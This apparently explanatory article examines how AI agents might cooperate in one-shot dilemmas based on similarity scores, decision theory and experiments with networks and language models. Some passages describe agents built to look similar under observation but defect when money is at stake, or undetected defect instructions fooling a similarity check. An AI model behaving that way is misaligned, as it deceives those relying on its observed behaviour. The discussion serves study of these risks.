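Each fund's noise, Zᵢ, is independent of the other's. Suppose each Zᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the funds submit thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4. Each fund then sees a difference score of 1/4 plus its own noise. The fund with the lower threshold cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which happens 25% of the time. The other cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which happens 50% of the time.

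### What a fund gains by being slightly stricter

If both funds submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and each gets G. Suppose Fund 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount δ.

1. The gap is now δ, so both funds see δ plus noise.
2. Fund 2 cooperates if δ + Z₂ ≤ 1, which has probability 1 − δ.
3. Fund 1 cooperates if δ + Z₁ ≤ 1 − δ, which has probability 1 − 2δ.

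Fund 1's defection rises twice as fast as Fund 2's, because lowering the threshold makes Fund 1 stricter and also raises the score it sees. With 1 for its own defection and G for Fund 2's cooperation, Fund 1's expected payoff is

2δ + G(1 − δ) = G − δ(G − 2).

Fund 1 loses from the change if G is above 2 and gains if G is below 2. In the example, G is exactly 2, so the funds are indifferent to the change.

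| Fund 1's threshold (Fund 2's is 1) | Fund 1 cooperates | Fund 2 cooperates | Fund 1's payoff at G = 1.5 | Fund 1's payoff at G = 2 | Fund 1's payoff at G = 3 | Fund 2's payoff at G = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.55 | 2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 1.63 | 2 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.75 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

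The row for 0.9 shows the advantage over the copy test. If the funds meant to submit the same threshold but missed by 0.1, they would still get 2 and 1.7, whereas two mismatched CliqueBots get 1 each. The row for 0.5 shows the disadvantage, because Fund 1 never cooperates but Fund 2 cooperates half the time. Fund 2 gets 0.5, when it could have secured 1 by defecting. The ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01 never loses more than 0.01 in this way.

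The same condition determines whether each of these rules can sustain cooperation: for every percentage point a fund adds to its own defection, its partner's defection must rise by at least 1/G points. CliqueBot always defects in response to a change of text, and the ε-grounded FairBot responds at a rate of 1 − ε. The partner in the example responds at a rate of only 1/2, so G must be at least 2. A rule that tolerates differences can therefore sustain cooperation only if the difference score rises sharply enough when a fund moves towards defection.

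At G = 2, the indifference can lead both funds to lower payoffs, even though neither loses anything by its own moves. Fund 1 can drop its threshold to 1/2 without lowering its payoff. Matching that threshold is then one of Fund 2's best replies, since it raises Fund 2's payoff from 0.5 to 1.5. Fund 1 can next drop to 1/4, again without loss, and Fund 2 can match it again. After each round of matching, both funds have less, with payoffs falling from 2 to 1.5, then to 1.25, and so on towards 1.

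### The shape of the noise

Two propositions describe the equilibria when principals can submit only threshold policies of this kind. By Proposition 1, there are exactly two kinds of equilibrium if the noise is uniform between 0 and some maximum ε and G is at least 2. In one, both thresholds are at or below 0 and both funds always defect. In the other, both funds submit the same threshold, which is above 0 and at most ε. If G is above 2, this second kind is strict, so any deviation makes the deviator worse off. With a shared threshold θ, both funds cooperate with probability θ/ε. Full cooperation is therefore only the best of a range of equilibria, and the funds still have to settle on one.

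The size of ε doesn't affect whether full cooperation is an equilibrium. In an earlier interview with Filan on his podcast AXRP, Oesterheld pointed out that it remains one even if the noise ranges from 0 to 100,000. The funds submit thresholds of 100,000, and multiplying the noise and all the thresholds by the same number leaves the game unchanged. This works only because thresholds have no upper limit. If two policies could never differ by more than 1, a defector could add at most 1 to its partner's score, too little to notice when the noise ranges up to 100,000.

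Proposition 2 covers noise with a single peak, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution, when G is 2. It assumes the noise has some chance of falling in any interval. The funds are then in equilibrium if and only if their thresholds are equal and no higher than the peak. With normal noise centred on 0, they therefore cooperate at most half the time and get at most 1.5 each, however small the noise is, which Filan found surprisingly harsh.

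The cause is the two-to-one ratio from the earlier calculation. If Fund 1 lowers a shared threshold θ by Δ, Fund 2 stops cooperating when its noise is between θ − Δ and θ, but Fund 1 stops when its noise is between θ − 2Δ and θ. At G = 2, the change doesn't benefit Fund 1 only if the upper half of Fund 1's range is at least as likely as the lower half. That holds for every Δ only when θ is on the rising side of the noise distribution's peak. A larger G makes the condition much easier to meet. At G = 3, by the same comparison, both funds can cooperate slightly more than 95% of the time under normal noise. They can't reach 100% when the noise has no upper limit, because they would have to cooperate at every possible score, and each could then defect without consequence.

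### Lopsided and equal outcomes

So far, the score doesn't have to be a sensible measure of difference. Without that requirement, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove a folk theorem that matches the one for programs that read each other's code. The theorem lets principals submit any threshold policy, including ones that play some other pair of strategies below and above the threshold. A combination of strategies is then the outcome of an equilibrium under some score if and only if it gives each player at least its minimax value. This is true even if the score can only be 0 or 1 and must be the same for both agents.

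The construction is essentially Tennenholtz's copy test. The score is 0 if both principals submit exactly the intended policies, which then act as intended, and 1 if either submits anything else, which triggers the punishment. One possible result at G = 2 is that Fund 1 always cooperates and Fund 2 cooperates two thirds of the time, for payoffs of about 1.33 and 2.33. Supporting this result requires a score of 0 for these two different policies, as if they were identical, and a score of 1 if Fund 2 instead submits an exact copy of Fund 1's policy.

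A uniqueness theorem rules out such results when the score behaves more like a measure of difference. It applies to threshold policies in the wider sense, and makes two assumptions about the game. The game must be symmetric, so that swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs. Payoffs must also split, as the funds' do, into one part for each player's action. The score has to meet these conditions:

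- Copies minimise it. A policy is at least as likely to get a score below any given value against its copy as against any other policy.
- It is symmetric. Swapping the two policies, or swapping which agent sees which score, doesn't change the probabilities.
- High scores carry no information. Whatever a principal wants to play, it can find a policy that plays almost exactly that and also makes the partner's above-threshold response as likely as possible.

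An equilibrium is best if no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Under these assumptions, any best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. If there are several such equilibria, they all give that same payoff.

The main step in the proof is that a disadvantaged principal can copy the other's policy. In the lopsided example, Fund 1 gets 1.33. If it submits Fund 2's policy instead, the two policies are identical, so both funds cooperate at least two thirds of the time and Fund 1 gets at least 1.67. The lopsided pair is therefore not an equilibrium.

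Dropping an assumption can make outcomes unequal again. If only Fund 2 occasionally sees a high score when facing an exact copy, it defects slightly more often than Fund 1, so the fund with worse information does better. Payoffs also don't split into two separate parts in a game where the players must both cooperate and decide who gives way. Similarity can then secure cooperation, but it doesn't determine who gives way.

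### Funds of different sizes

The copying argument also explains why the game must be symmetric. A principal can copy another's policy only if both have the same actions available, with the same consequences. In the example, the funds are in equal positions only because they have equal budgets.

Suppose Fund 1 has $10,000 and Fund 2 has $20,000. If both give everything locally, their payoffs are 3 and 6 (in tens of thousands of units). The score could be defined so that the funds count as alike when they give the same number of dollars to the climate. Both would then give $10,000 to the climate, and their payoffs would be 4 and 7, a gain of 1 each. Alternatively, the funds could count as alike when they give the same share of their budgets. If both gave everything to the climate, each would get 6, so Fund 1 would gain 3 and Fund 2 would gain nothing.

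Both definitions are reasonable, and both give each fund at least its minimax value. But they divide the benefits of cooperation very differently. Fund 2 would insist on the first and Fund 1 would prefer the second, so they would have to bargain over which definition of similarity to use. This is again the problem of choosing among equilibria, which the uniqueness theorem solves only for players in equal positions.

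### Training networks to use a score

In the funds' game, cooperating takes a single donation. To find out whether machine-learning systems could learn similarity-based cooperation when cooperating is itself difficult, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues built a high-dimensional version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An action in this game is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One fixed function, f_C, counts as cooperating and another, f_D, as defecting. If the players choose f₁ and f₂, player 1's payoff is

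u₁ = −[distance(f₁, f_D) + G × distance(f₂, f_C)],

where distances are averages over a set of inputs, and the distance between f_C and f_D counts as 1. With G = 5, mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −5 each. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner −6, so adding 6 to every payoff gives the standard form.

Each policy was a neural network with about 9,000 parameters, which received the difference score along with the ten numbers. The score was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, plus noise between 0 and 0.1. The networks then trained by alternating best responses, in which each network in turn adjusted its parameters to raise its own payoff against the other's current version. The adjustments accounted for how changing a network also changes the score. Oesterheld told Filan on AXRP that without this, a network learns to defect.

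None of the 26 runs that started from random parameters produced mutual cooperation. The average payoff was −5.26, slightly worse than full defection. A network benefits from cooperating with similar policies only if the other side already does the same. A random network doesn't, so the best response to it is to defect. Once both networks defect, neither gains by learning anything else. Adrian Hutter had run into the same problem in 2020 while trying to train programs that simulate each other.

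The remedy was a short period of pretraining. Each network learned to maximise the sum of its payoffs against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. In this game, that means cooperating with copies and defecting against random opponents. Separately pretrained networks cooperated almost fully when first paired. After alternating best-response training, 26 of 28 pairs still cooperated partially. The average payoff across all runs and both players was about −2.77, which is 56% of the way from full defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, in line with the uniqueness theorem.

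These partial successes appear to be equilibria, at least against small changes. The researchers randomly altered the parameters of each final network 10,000 times. In all but one of the successful runs, no alteration raised the network's payoff, and in the remaining run, three did. Right after pretraining, almost half of such alterations raised the payoff. Pretraining therefore did not produce an equilibrium by itself, and the networks became less cooperative on the way to one.

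Oesterheld's explanation to Filan was that the pretrained networks respond too weakly to the score. If a network cooperates about equally at every score between 0 and 0.1, its partner can defect without losing anything as long as the score stays in that range. The lost cooperation also tends not to return, because once a network cooperates only 60% of the time with an exact copy, its partner has no incentive that would bring the rate back to 100%.

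A simplified model in the paper shows how steep the response must be. Suppose a policy always cooperates at a score of 0, and its probability of cooperating falls in a straight line to zero at a score of a. The score is the average gap between the two policies' cooperation probabilities, taken over scores from 0 to K, plus uniform noise between 0 and ε. If a and K are both larger than ε, two copies of the policy are in equilibrium if and only if

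1 + aK/ε ≤ G.

With ε = 0.1, K = 0.2 and the funds' G = 2, a can be at most 0.5. Two funds with a = 0.5 cooperate 90% of the time, and the noise alone makes them defect the rest of the time. With the gentler response of a = 1, they would cooperate 95% of the time, but each could then gain by defecting more.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. In many games, the best reply to a random opponent does badly against a competent one. Learning to tell copies from random networks may also not teach an agent to recognise an uncooperative opponent that has been trained, so it may cooperate with policies that are too different from its own. They also tried Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which each network accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. LOLA sometimes found cooperation without pretraining, but its success depended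 heavily on the random starting point. With the most successful of the settings they retested, 12 of 20 runs ended in some cooperation, which was stable in only five.

The 2023 experiment used hardware as modest as a laptop processor and networks that are tiny by current standards. It shows that training can find these equilibria, but provides little evidence about how large models would behave. In later work on the same idea, Duclaux and colleagues calculate equilibria for a fixed set of programs that have partial information about each other, and Kundu and colleagues give existing language models similarity scores without training them to use the scores.

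### A score that both funds could trust

A useful score has to measure how similarly the agents approach the game they are about to play. Oesterheld told Filan on AXRP that broad similarity is not enough, because two programs could share 99% of their code and differ in the 1% that decides whether to cooperate. If the funds' score counted differing lines of code, thousands of lines about Town 1 and Town 2 would make two suitable partners look very different, and changing one line from cooperating to defecting would hardly affect the score.

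Filan raised a case very close to that of Fund 1 and Fund 2, in which two agents are willing to cooperate with each other but would do different things if cooperation broke down. Oesterheld thought that a score could ignore this difference by comparing only what the policies do when they face a similar opponent. The funds' local projects would then not affect the score, and the funds could cooperate despite their cause-specific code.

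A player has an undetectable deviation if it can switch to a program that plays any action it chooses while looking the same to its partner. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always do this, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are those of the base game's equilibria, which for the funds means mutual defection. They also reran their simulations of eight programs, with G set to 3, and varied how much information each program received about its opponent's identity. Programs that required 80% confidence in a suitable partner had no cooperative equilibrium when the signal removed 47% of their uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The sudden jump depends on an assumption about the open question of proof length, but a clear enough signal led to full cooperation either way.

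Comparing source code also worked in these simulations, but there were only eight known programs, so any clue about the text helped to identify the opponent. Real funds could write a new program to fool the comparison.

The score could come from a mediator that both funds trust. It would need to see both policies, but the funds would not have to show them to each other, so competitors might accept the arrangement. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) studies a more powerful mediator, which acts for any agent that chooses to let it. Such a mediator could send both donations to the climate if both funds signed up and, if only one signed up, keep that fund's money local. A mediator that only reports a score leaves the funds in control of their money, but they must still be sure that it examined the policies that will actually run.

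The funds could also tolerate some tampering. Suppose a fund that always defects can trick its partner into seeing a score of 0 with probability m, and the partner otherwise sees the true score and defects. The trick has the same effect as the ε-grounded FairBot's unconditional cooperation, so a fund gains nothing by defecting as long as m is at most 1 − 1/G, which is one half in this example.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues suggest that agents might not need a mediator if they can see that their policies came from the same code base. They also conjecture that it could be enough to know that similar learning procedures produced both policies. Either kind of evidence would be easier to obtain than a comparison of the finished policies, but it would work only if the principals couldn't change the agents' decisions afterwards. Otherwise, as with shared weights, Fund 1's prompt could include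 an instruction to defect that would go undetected.

Kundu and colleagues observe that the 2023 work assumes a way to construct the score. They propose basing it on the agents' observed decisions and reasoning instead of their architecture, training or prompts. Two funds with different prompts could then count as similar, provided that the agents' behavior under observation predicts what they will do with the money.

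## Similarity as evidence of what the other will choose

In the games so far, principals chose the code, and changing one side's code could alter what the other side did. Now suppose the code is final. Fund 1's agent must decide where to put its $10,000. It can't read Fund 2's code, and nothing it does will reach Fund 2's agent before that agent decides. It knows only that the other agent reasons much as it does. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this similarity is a reason to cooperate.

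### Cooperating with a copy

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that it is, and called this way of thinking "superrationality". An agent that faces an exact copy of itself could reason like this:

1. The other agent applies the same reasoning as I do to the same problem.
2. So it will make the same choice as I do, whatever that is.
3. So we will either both cooperate or both defect.
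4. I get 2 if we both cooperate and 1 if we both defect.
5. So I should cooperate.

Causal decision theorists, such as the philosopher David Lewis, can accept the first four steps but reject the fifth. The agents decide separately, so Fund 1's choice has no effect on Fund 2's, and Fund 1 gains an extra 1 by defecting whatever Fund 2 does. On this view, an agent that finds itself cooperating has learned that its copy is probably cooperating too, but it still gets 1 less than it would have by defecting.

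Evidential decision theorists reply that this comparison counts outcomes that can't happen, because copies never choose differently. In their view, an agent should pick the action that it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. It should therefore work out its expected payoff separately for each action, using the probabilities that hold if it takes that action:

- cooperating: G × P(other cooperates, given that I cooperate)
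- defecting: 1 + G × P(other cooperates, given that I defect)

Cooperating is better if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 1/G. With an exact copy the difference is 1, so the agent cooperates in every dilemma of this form. A causal decision theorist uses the same probability in both lines, so the difference is 0 and cooperating is never better, however large G is.

In the difference-score games of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, 1/G was also the rate at which a partner's defection must rise with one's own. The partner in those games reacts to a real change in the agent's policy, so causal decision theorists accept the calculation. They object only when the partner doesn't react and the only change is in what the agent expects the partner to do.

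This argument is unresolved, and Kundu and colleagues doubt that their own work on similar agents can settle it. They do point out that the evidential view seems less strange if we treat two exact copies as one agent that makes the same decision twice and can't remember the first time. Evidential reasoning then amounts to changing the decision on both occasions, and causal reasoning to changing it only on the current one. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases where causal decision theory leads an agent to choose inconsistently over time.

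Principals also risk being exploited by each other when their agents cooperate because of similarity. Suppose both funds use evidential agents that cooperate with each other, and neither agent can check the other's code. Fund 1's principal could secretly replace its agent with one that always defects. Fund 2's agent would still cooperate, so Fund 1 would get 3 and Fund 2 would get 0. A pair of these agents is therefore not a program equilibrium, unlike a pair of CliqueBots. To deter the swap, Fund 2's agent would need evidence of similarity that would change if Fund 1 replaced its agent.

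### From a copy to a near-copy

With a near-copy, the second step weakens to "it will probably make the same choice as I do". Kundu and colleagues imagine two agents that gave the same answers 95% of the time in extensive tests. That agreement alone doesn't establish the gap the evidential argument needs between the other agent's probability of cooperating if I cooperate and its probability of cooperating if I defect. Two agents that each cooperate 97.5% of the time, independently and at random, also make matching choices about 95% of the time. For these agents, the gap is zero, and either would gain by defecting.

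Kundu and colleagues therefore use a different measure, the similarity level b. It is the probability, as one agent sees it, that the other would change its choice in the same way if the first agent changed its own. With probability 1 − b, the other sticks to what it was going to do anyway. The gap between the two probabilities is then exactly b. For the funds, with G = 2, the expected payoffs are:

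| b | If Fund 2 would otherwise defect: Fund 1 cooperates / defects | If Fund 2 would otherwise cooperate: Fund 1 cooperates / defects | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 / 1 | 2 / 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 / 1 | 2 / 2.6 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 3 | −1 |

Each 0.1 drop in b reduces the advantage of cooperating by 0.2, and the advice changes only when b falls below 1/2. A stray space, which would make the copy test fail, would hardly affect b. The agents don't need to share an identity either. In experiments with language models, Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, found as much cooperation with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy.

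This tolerance leaves Fund 1's agent open to some exploitation. At b = 0.9, if Fund 2 would otherwise defect, the agent has a 10% chance of cooperating alone and getting 0. It accepts that risk because its expected payoff is 1.8.

### The b-similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept for symmetric games. Suppose both players use the strategy s, and one of them considers switching to s′. It expects the other to switch too with probability b and to stay with s otherwise. The pair is a b-similarity equilibrium if no such switch looks profitable to either player:

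u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s) for every s′.

Here u is the player's expected payoff, with the player's own strategy as the first argument. The second argument on the right is a mixture of s′ and s.

At b = 0 the other player never follows, so the right-hand side is u(s′, s) and the condition defines an ordinary Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 the other player always follows, so the right-hand side is u(s′, s′). The players must then use whichever shared strategy gives the highest payoff to each of them, and therefore the highest total.

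To find the threshold for the funds, suppose both cooperate with probability x, and Fund 1 considers cooperating with probability y instead. It expects Fund 2 to cooperate with probability (1 − b)x + by, so its expected payoff is

(1 − y) + G[(1 − b)x + by] = 1 + G(1 − b)x + y(Gb − 1).

Only the last term depends on y. If b is above 1/G, Fund 1 does best with y = 1 whatever x is, so full cooperation is the only equilibrium, and if b is below 1/G, the only equilibrium is full defection. For the funds, the threshold is 1/2. Kundu and colleagues get the same figure for this game, and thresholds of 1/5 and 1/10 when G is 5 and 10. Programs that read each other's code can sustain a range of outcomes, but here there is more than one equilibrium only when b is exactly 1/G.

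The threshold can be much lower in a larger group. Suppose ten funds all value the climate at 2 per dollar and their own towns at 3. A fund that cooperates still gives up 1, but nine partners might now do the same, and each one's cooperation is worth 2 to it. Cooperating is worthwhile if 9 × 2 × b is above 1, so b only has to exceed 1/18. The threshold falls this far because each fund gets the full benefit of every donation to the climate. Groups that have to divide the benefit don't gain as much from their size. In a three-player game that Kundu and colleagues study, each contribution grows by half and the players split the result equally. The threshold there is again 1/2.

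Kundu and colleagues also prove a general bound on how much near-copies can lose compared with exact copies. Let R be the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs, and let n be the number of players. In any b-similarity equilibrium, each player gets within

R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

of what it would get under the best shared strategy. The reason is that a player who switches to that strategy expects all the others to follow with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and if they don't, it falls short by at most R. Since the switch can't look profitable in equilibrium, the equilibrium payoff must be at least as good as this gamble.

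For the two funds, R is 3, so at b = 0.9 the upper bound on the loss is 0.3. The actual loss is zero, because both funds cooperate when b is above 1/2. The bound is weak for large groups. With ten players and b = 0.9, it is 61% of R, and b would have to be about 0.988 to bring it below 10%.

Some games have no b-similarity equilibrium unless b is 0 or 1. Kundu and colleagues give an example that resembles rock, paper, scissors, except that a tie gives each player 1, a win gives 2 and a loss gives −2. If both players choose rock, each gets 1. Switching to paper gives 1 if the other follows and 2 if it doesn't, which averages 2 − b, so the switch is tempting whenever b is below 1. If both players pick each action with equal probability, each gets 1/3 on average. Switching to rock still gives 1/3 if the other keeps randomising, but gives 1 if the other follows, so this switch is tempting whenever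 b is above 0. A similar argument rules out every other mixture. Kundu and colleagues prove that this problem can't arise in symmetric games with two players and two actions, so the funds always have an equilibrium. But a pricing game with four possible prices has none when b is between 2/5 and 1/2.

### One half or three quarters

Psychologists have a similar theory with a different threshold. *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023) defines similarity as the probability p that both players make the same choice. If one of the funds cooperates, the other cooperates with probability p, so the expected payoff of cooperating is 2p. The expected payoff of defecting is p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Cooperating is better when p is above 3/4.

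The two thresholds are consistent because they use different scales for similarity. Two unrelated agents that toss fair coins have b = 0, but they match half the time, so p = 1/2. If Fund 2's agent follows Fund 1's with probability b and otherwise tosses a coin, then p = b + (1 − b)/2 = (1 + b)/2, so b = 1/2 corresponds to p = 3/4.

The evidential formula gives the same answer. Fischer and Savranevski assume that the chance of a match, p, is the same whichever action a player takes. The other fund then cooperates with probability p if Fund 1 cooperates and 1 − p if Fund 1 defects. The difference, 2p − 1, exceeds 1/G when p is above 1/2 + 1/(2G).

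| G | Threshold for b | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The scales also differ at zero. At p = 0 the players are certain to choose differently, whereas at b = 0 their choices are independent. Sometimes no single value of p fits. For example, if Fund 2's agent would otherwise defect, it matches Fund 1's choice with probability b when Fund 1 cooperates and with certainty when Fund 1 defects.

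So neither agent can decide what to do from knowing only that they are "60% similar". If the figure is b, Fund 1's agent should expect a gap of 0.6 and cooperate. If it is p, the agent should expect a gap of only 0.2 and defect.

Fischer and Savranevski offer their rule both as a description of how people behave and as a way to maximise payoffs. They had pairs of strangers meet briefly and then play one-shot games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Together, the payoffs and the players' impressions of how similar they were predicted their choices. This supports the rule as a description of behaviour, but a causal decision theorist can agree that people reason this way and still think they are wrong to.

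### Funds that value their causes differently

The funds' different causes don't by themselves weaken the evidential argument, because both agents face the same choice with the same payoffs. Fund 2's cause-specific code matters only if it affects how its agent makes that choice.

Differences in how strongly the funds care cause more trouble. Suppose Fund 2 values its own town at 3.5 per dollar. Kundu and colleagues let each player have its own b but define their equilibrium only for symmetric games, so the calculation below extends their definition. It counts the funds as making the same choice when both give to the climate or when each gives to its own town.

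Fund 2's cost of cooperating is now 1.5 instead of 1, and it still gains 2 if Fund 1 cooperates. Fund 2 therefore needs 2b to be at least 1.5, so b must be at least 3/4. Fund 1 still needs b to be only 1/2 or more. On Fischer's scale, the thresholds are 7/8 for Fund 2 and 3/4 for Fund 1.

If both agents put b at 0.6, Fund 1 cooperates and Fund 2 defects. In the original figures, Fund 1 then gets 2 instead of the 3 it could have had by giving locally, and Fund 2 gets 5.5. But if Fund 1 knew Fund 2's values, its estimate of b was a mistake. It could have worked out that the same reasoning would lead Fund 2's agent to defect, so its own cooperation was no evidence of Fund 2's. Two agents can follow the same rule and still choose differently because they apply it to different numbers. Mutual cooperation makes sense to both agents only when each puts b at 3/4 or more. Between 1/2 and 3/4, an agent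 that understands its partner well will defect, and the funds miss a chance to get 4 each.

Defining "the same choice" differently could make cooperation possible in some of those cases. Suppose the funds can split their budgets, and Fund 1 giving its whole budget to the climate counts as the same choice as Fund 2 giving only a fraction k of its own. Fund 1 then needs b to be at least 1/(2k), and Fund 2 needs it to be at least 0.75k. When k is about 0.82, both thresholds are about 0.61, instead of 1/2 for Fund 1 and 3/4 for Fund 2, so both funds could cooperate at b = 0.65.

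However, the agents can't just choose the correspondence that suits them. The correct one depends on how much Fund 2's agent would actually give if it followed the reasoning that leads Fund 1's agent to give everything, and that depends on how both agents deal with unequal costs. With difference scores, the funds could at least bargain beforehand over the definition of similarity, but here the agents have to infer it.

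Fischer and Savranevski recognise that in an asymmetric game, one must first decide which outcomes count as similar choices. They suggest looking for outcomes where the players' payoffs are close. This works for the unequal funds with the original figures, since the payoffs are 4 and 4 if both give to the climate and 3 and 3.5 if both give locally, but at least 3 apart otherwise. But the scale of a fund's utility is arbitrary. If we triple all of Fund 2's figures, its preferences stay the same, but the closest payoffs are now 5 and 6, when Fund 1 gives locally and Fund 2 gives to the climate, so the method would treat opposite choices as similar. Comparing what the choices do, such as sending money to the climate, avoids this problem.

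### Agents that are unsure of their own algorithm

So far b has been a given number. Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, explain how an agent could arrive at such a number by itself. A conventional learning agent has beliefs about its environment, including the other agents in it, but treats its own policy as separate. Their "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes, each including its own policy and everyone else's. It has to predict its own actions, and it learns about itself by observing them.

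This produces the evidential link without any causal influence. Within each possible universe, the agents choose independently in any given round, but an agent doesn't know which universe it is in. When it considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which its policy cooperates, and some of these contain a partner with the same policy. The link comes from this uncertainty, so an agent that already knew both policies would learn nothing new about its partner from its own choice.

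Meulemans and colleagues work through an example with the funds' payoffs. Two agents play many rounds, but each cares only about the current one, so the prospect of later punishment doesn't affect its choice. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as drawn independently from a range of possible policies. Before the first round, the gap between the two conditional probabilities is α, so the agents cooperate in that round if α is above 1/2, the same threshold as before.

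If α is lower, they start by defecting, but they can still reach cooperation. In the example they are copies, so their moves always match, and each match raises the probability they assign to being copies. Suppose α is 1/4 and, by weight, half of the possible policies defect in the first round and a quarter defect in both of the first two. By Bayes' rule, the probability of facing a copy rises from 0.25 to 0.4 after one round of mutual defection and to 0.57 after two. That is above 1/2, so both agents cooperate from the third round on.

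This doesn't always happen. If the agents think it quite likely that an independent partner would defect forever, a long run of mutual defection is only weak evidence that the partner is a copy. When half the weight is on such policies, the agents never stop defecting unless α is above 1/3.

The result therefore depends on the starting belief. Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to defend a high α, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They extend the argument to partly similar agents by considering how well the two programs compress together. The funds' agents could score high on this measure despite their cause-specific code, because a shared reasoner would only have to be described once. But an agent with the same reasoner and an added instruction to always defect could also score high,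 because the instruction would add very little to the description.

Meulemans and colleagues define the embedded equilibrium to describe where such agents end up. Each agent's policy must be its best choice, given a commonly known rule for what the others would do if it took an action it never actually takes. This rule can allow for similarity between the agents, whereas in a Nash equilibrium the rule is that the others would carry on as before. Mutual cooperation between the funds is an embedded equilibrium if, under the rule, the other fund would still cooperate at most half the time when one defected, which is the same condition as b ≥ 1/2.

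A weakness of the concept is that agents who always cooperate never find out whether the rule is true. The problem is worse in a subjective version of the equilibrium, where each agent has its own beliefs, which only have to fit what it observes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if agents are also unsure of the payoffs, any fixed pattern of behaviour can be a subjective equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. They also describe a conventional agent that wrongly believes its own move causes its partner's. Two such agents can also settle on cooperation. Stable cooperation can therefore rest on accurate beliefs about similarity or on false ones that neither agent has tested.

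*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, reports this kind of cooperation in real AI systems. Agents built on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as language models) planned their moves in simple social dilemmas. The agents "consistently converge to stable cooperation", where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. Kundu and colleagues add that the agents judged how similar they were from full records of earlier play, either against each other or separately against the same computer-controlled opponents. The second arrangement is more informative about the funds, because agents that have never met can't be rewarding each other for past cooperation.

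The finding shows that planning agents can behave as the theory predicts. Their principals should welcome this only if the inferred similarity is real. A fund, for example, could train an agent to resemble its partner in every recorded game and then defect when money is at stake.

Agents can also learn to cooperate by a route that has nothing to do with evidential reasoning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models, networks that predict what comes next in a series, on a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies picked at random, without being told which was which. The agents ended up cooperating, and Weis and colleagues traced the process in three stages:

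1. Varied opponents taught an agent to work out whom it was facing and adapt during the game.
2. This made it open to extortion. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy of it learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, until both cooperated.

This depends on having many rounds in which to influence a partner, so it can't help two funds that meet only once. But in one control experiment, Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start whom they were facing, including whether it was another learning agent, and cooperation collapsed into mutual defection. Knowing that the partner was also a learner did not make the agents superrational, even though one of the two training methods had them plan with a model that predicted their own moves along with their partner's. A likely reason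 is that the agents made some of their choices at random during training. Their records would then include many rounds in which one agent defected and the other didn't, which would give the model no basis for predicting that the partner will change its move when the agent does.

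## How language models respond to partners that are like them

The small networks in the last experiment learned to play the dilemma from scratch. A fund is more likely to give instructions to a ready-made language model. Whether two such agents cooperate depends on how the models respond when told that their partner is similar.

### A score from 0 to 100%

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues tested this on nine models. They gave each model the payoffs of the funds' game, told it to maximise its own points, and said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. According to the prompt, the figure described how alike the two agents reason about the same strategic problem, and the other agent saw it too. Each model then chose a probability of cooperating. With ten answers per similarity level, a single answer can move a cooperation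 rate by ten percentage points.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

The other three behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Two copies of it, truthfully told that they are 100% similar, would therefore get 1 each instead of 2, whereas copies of CliqueBot cooperate with each other. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the set, mixed the two actions throughout and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, then fell back to zero at higher scores.

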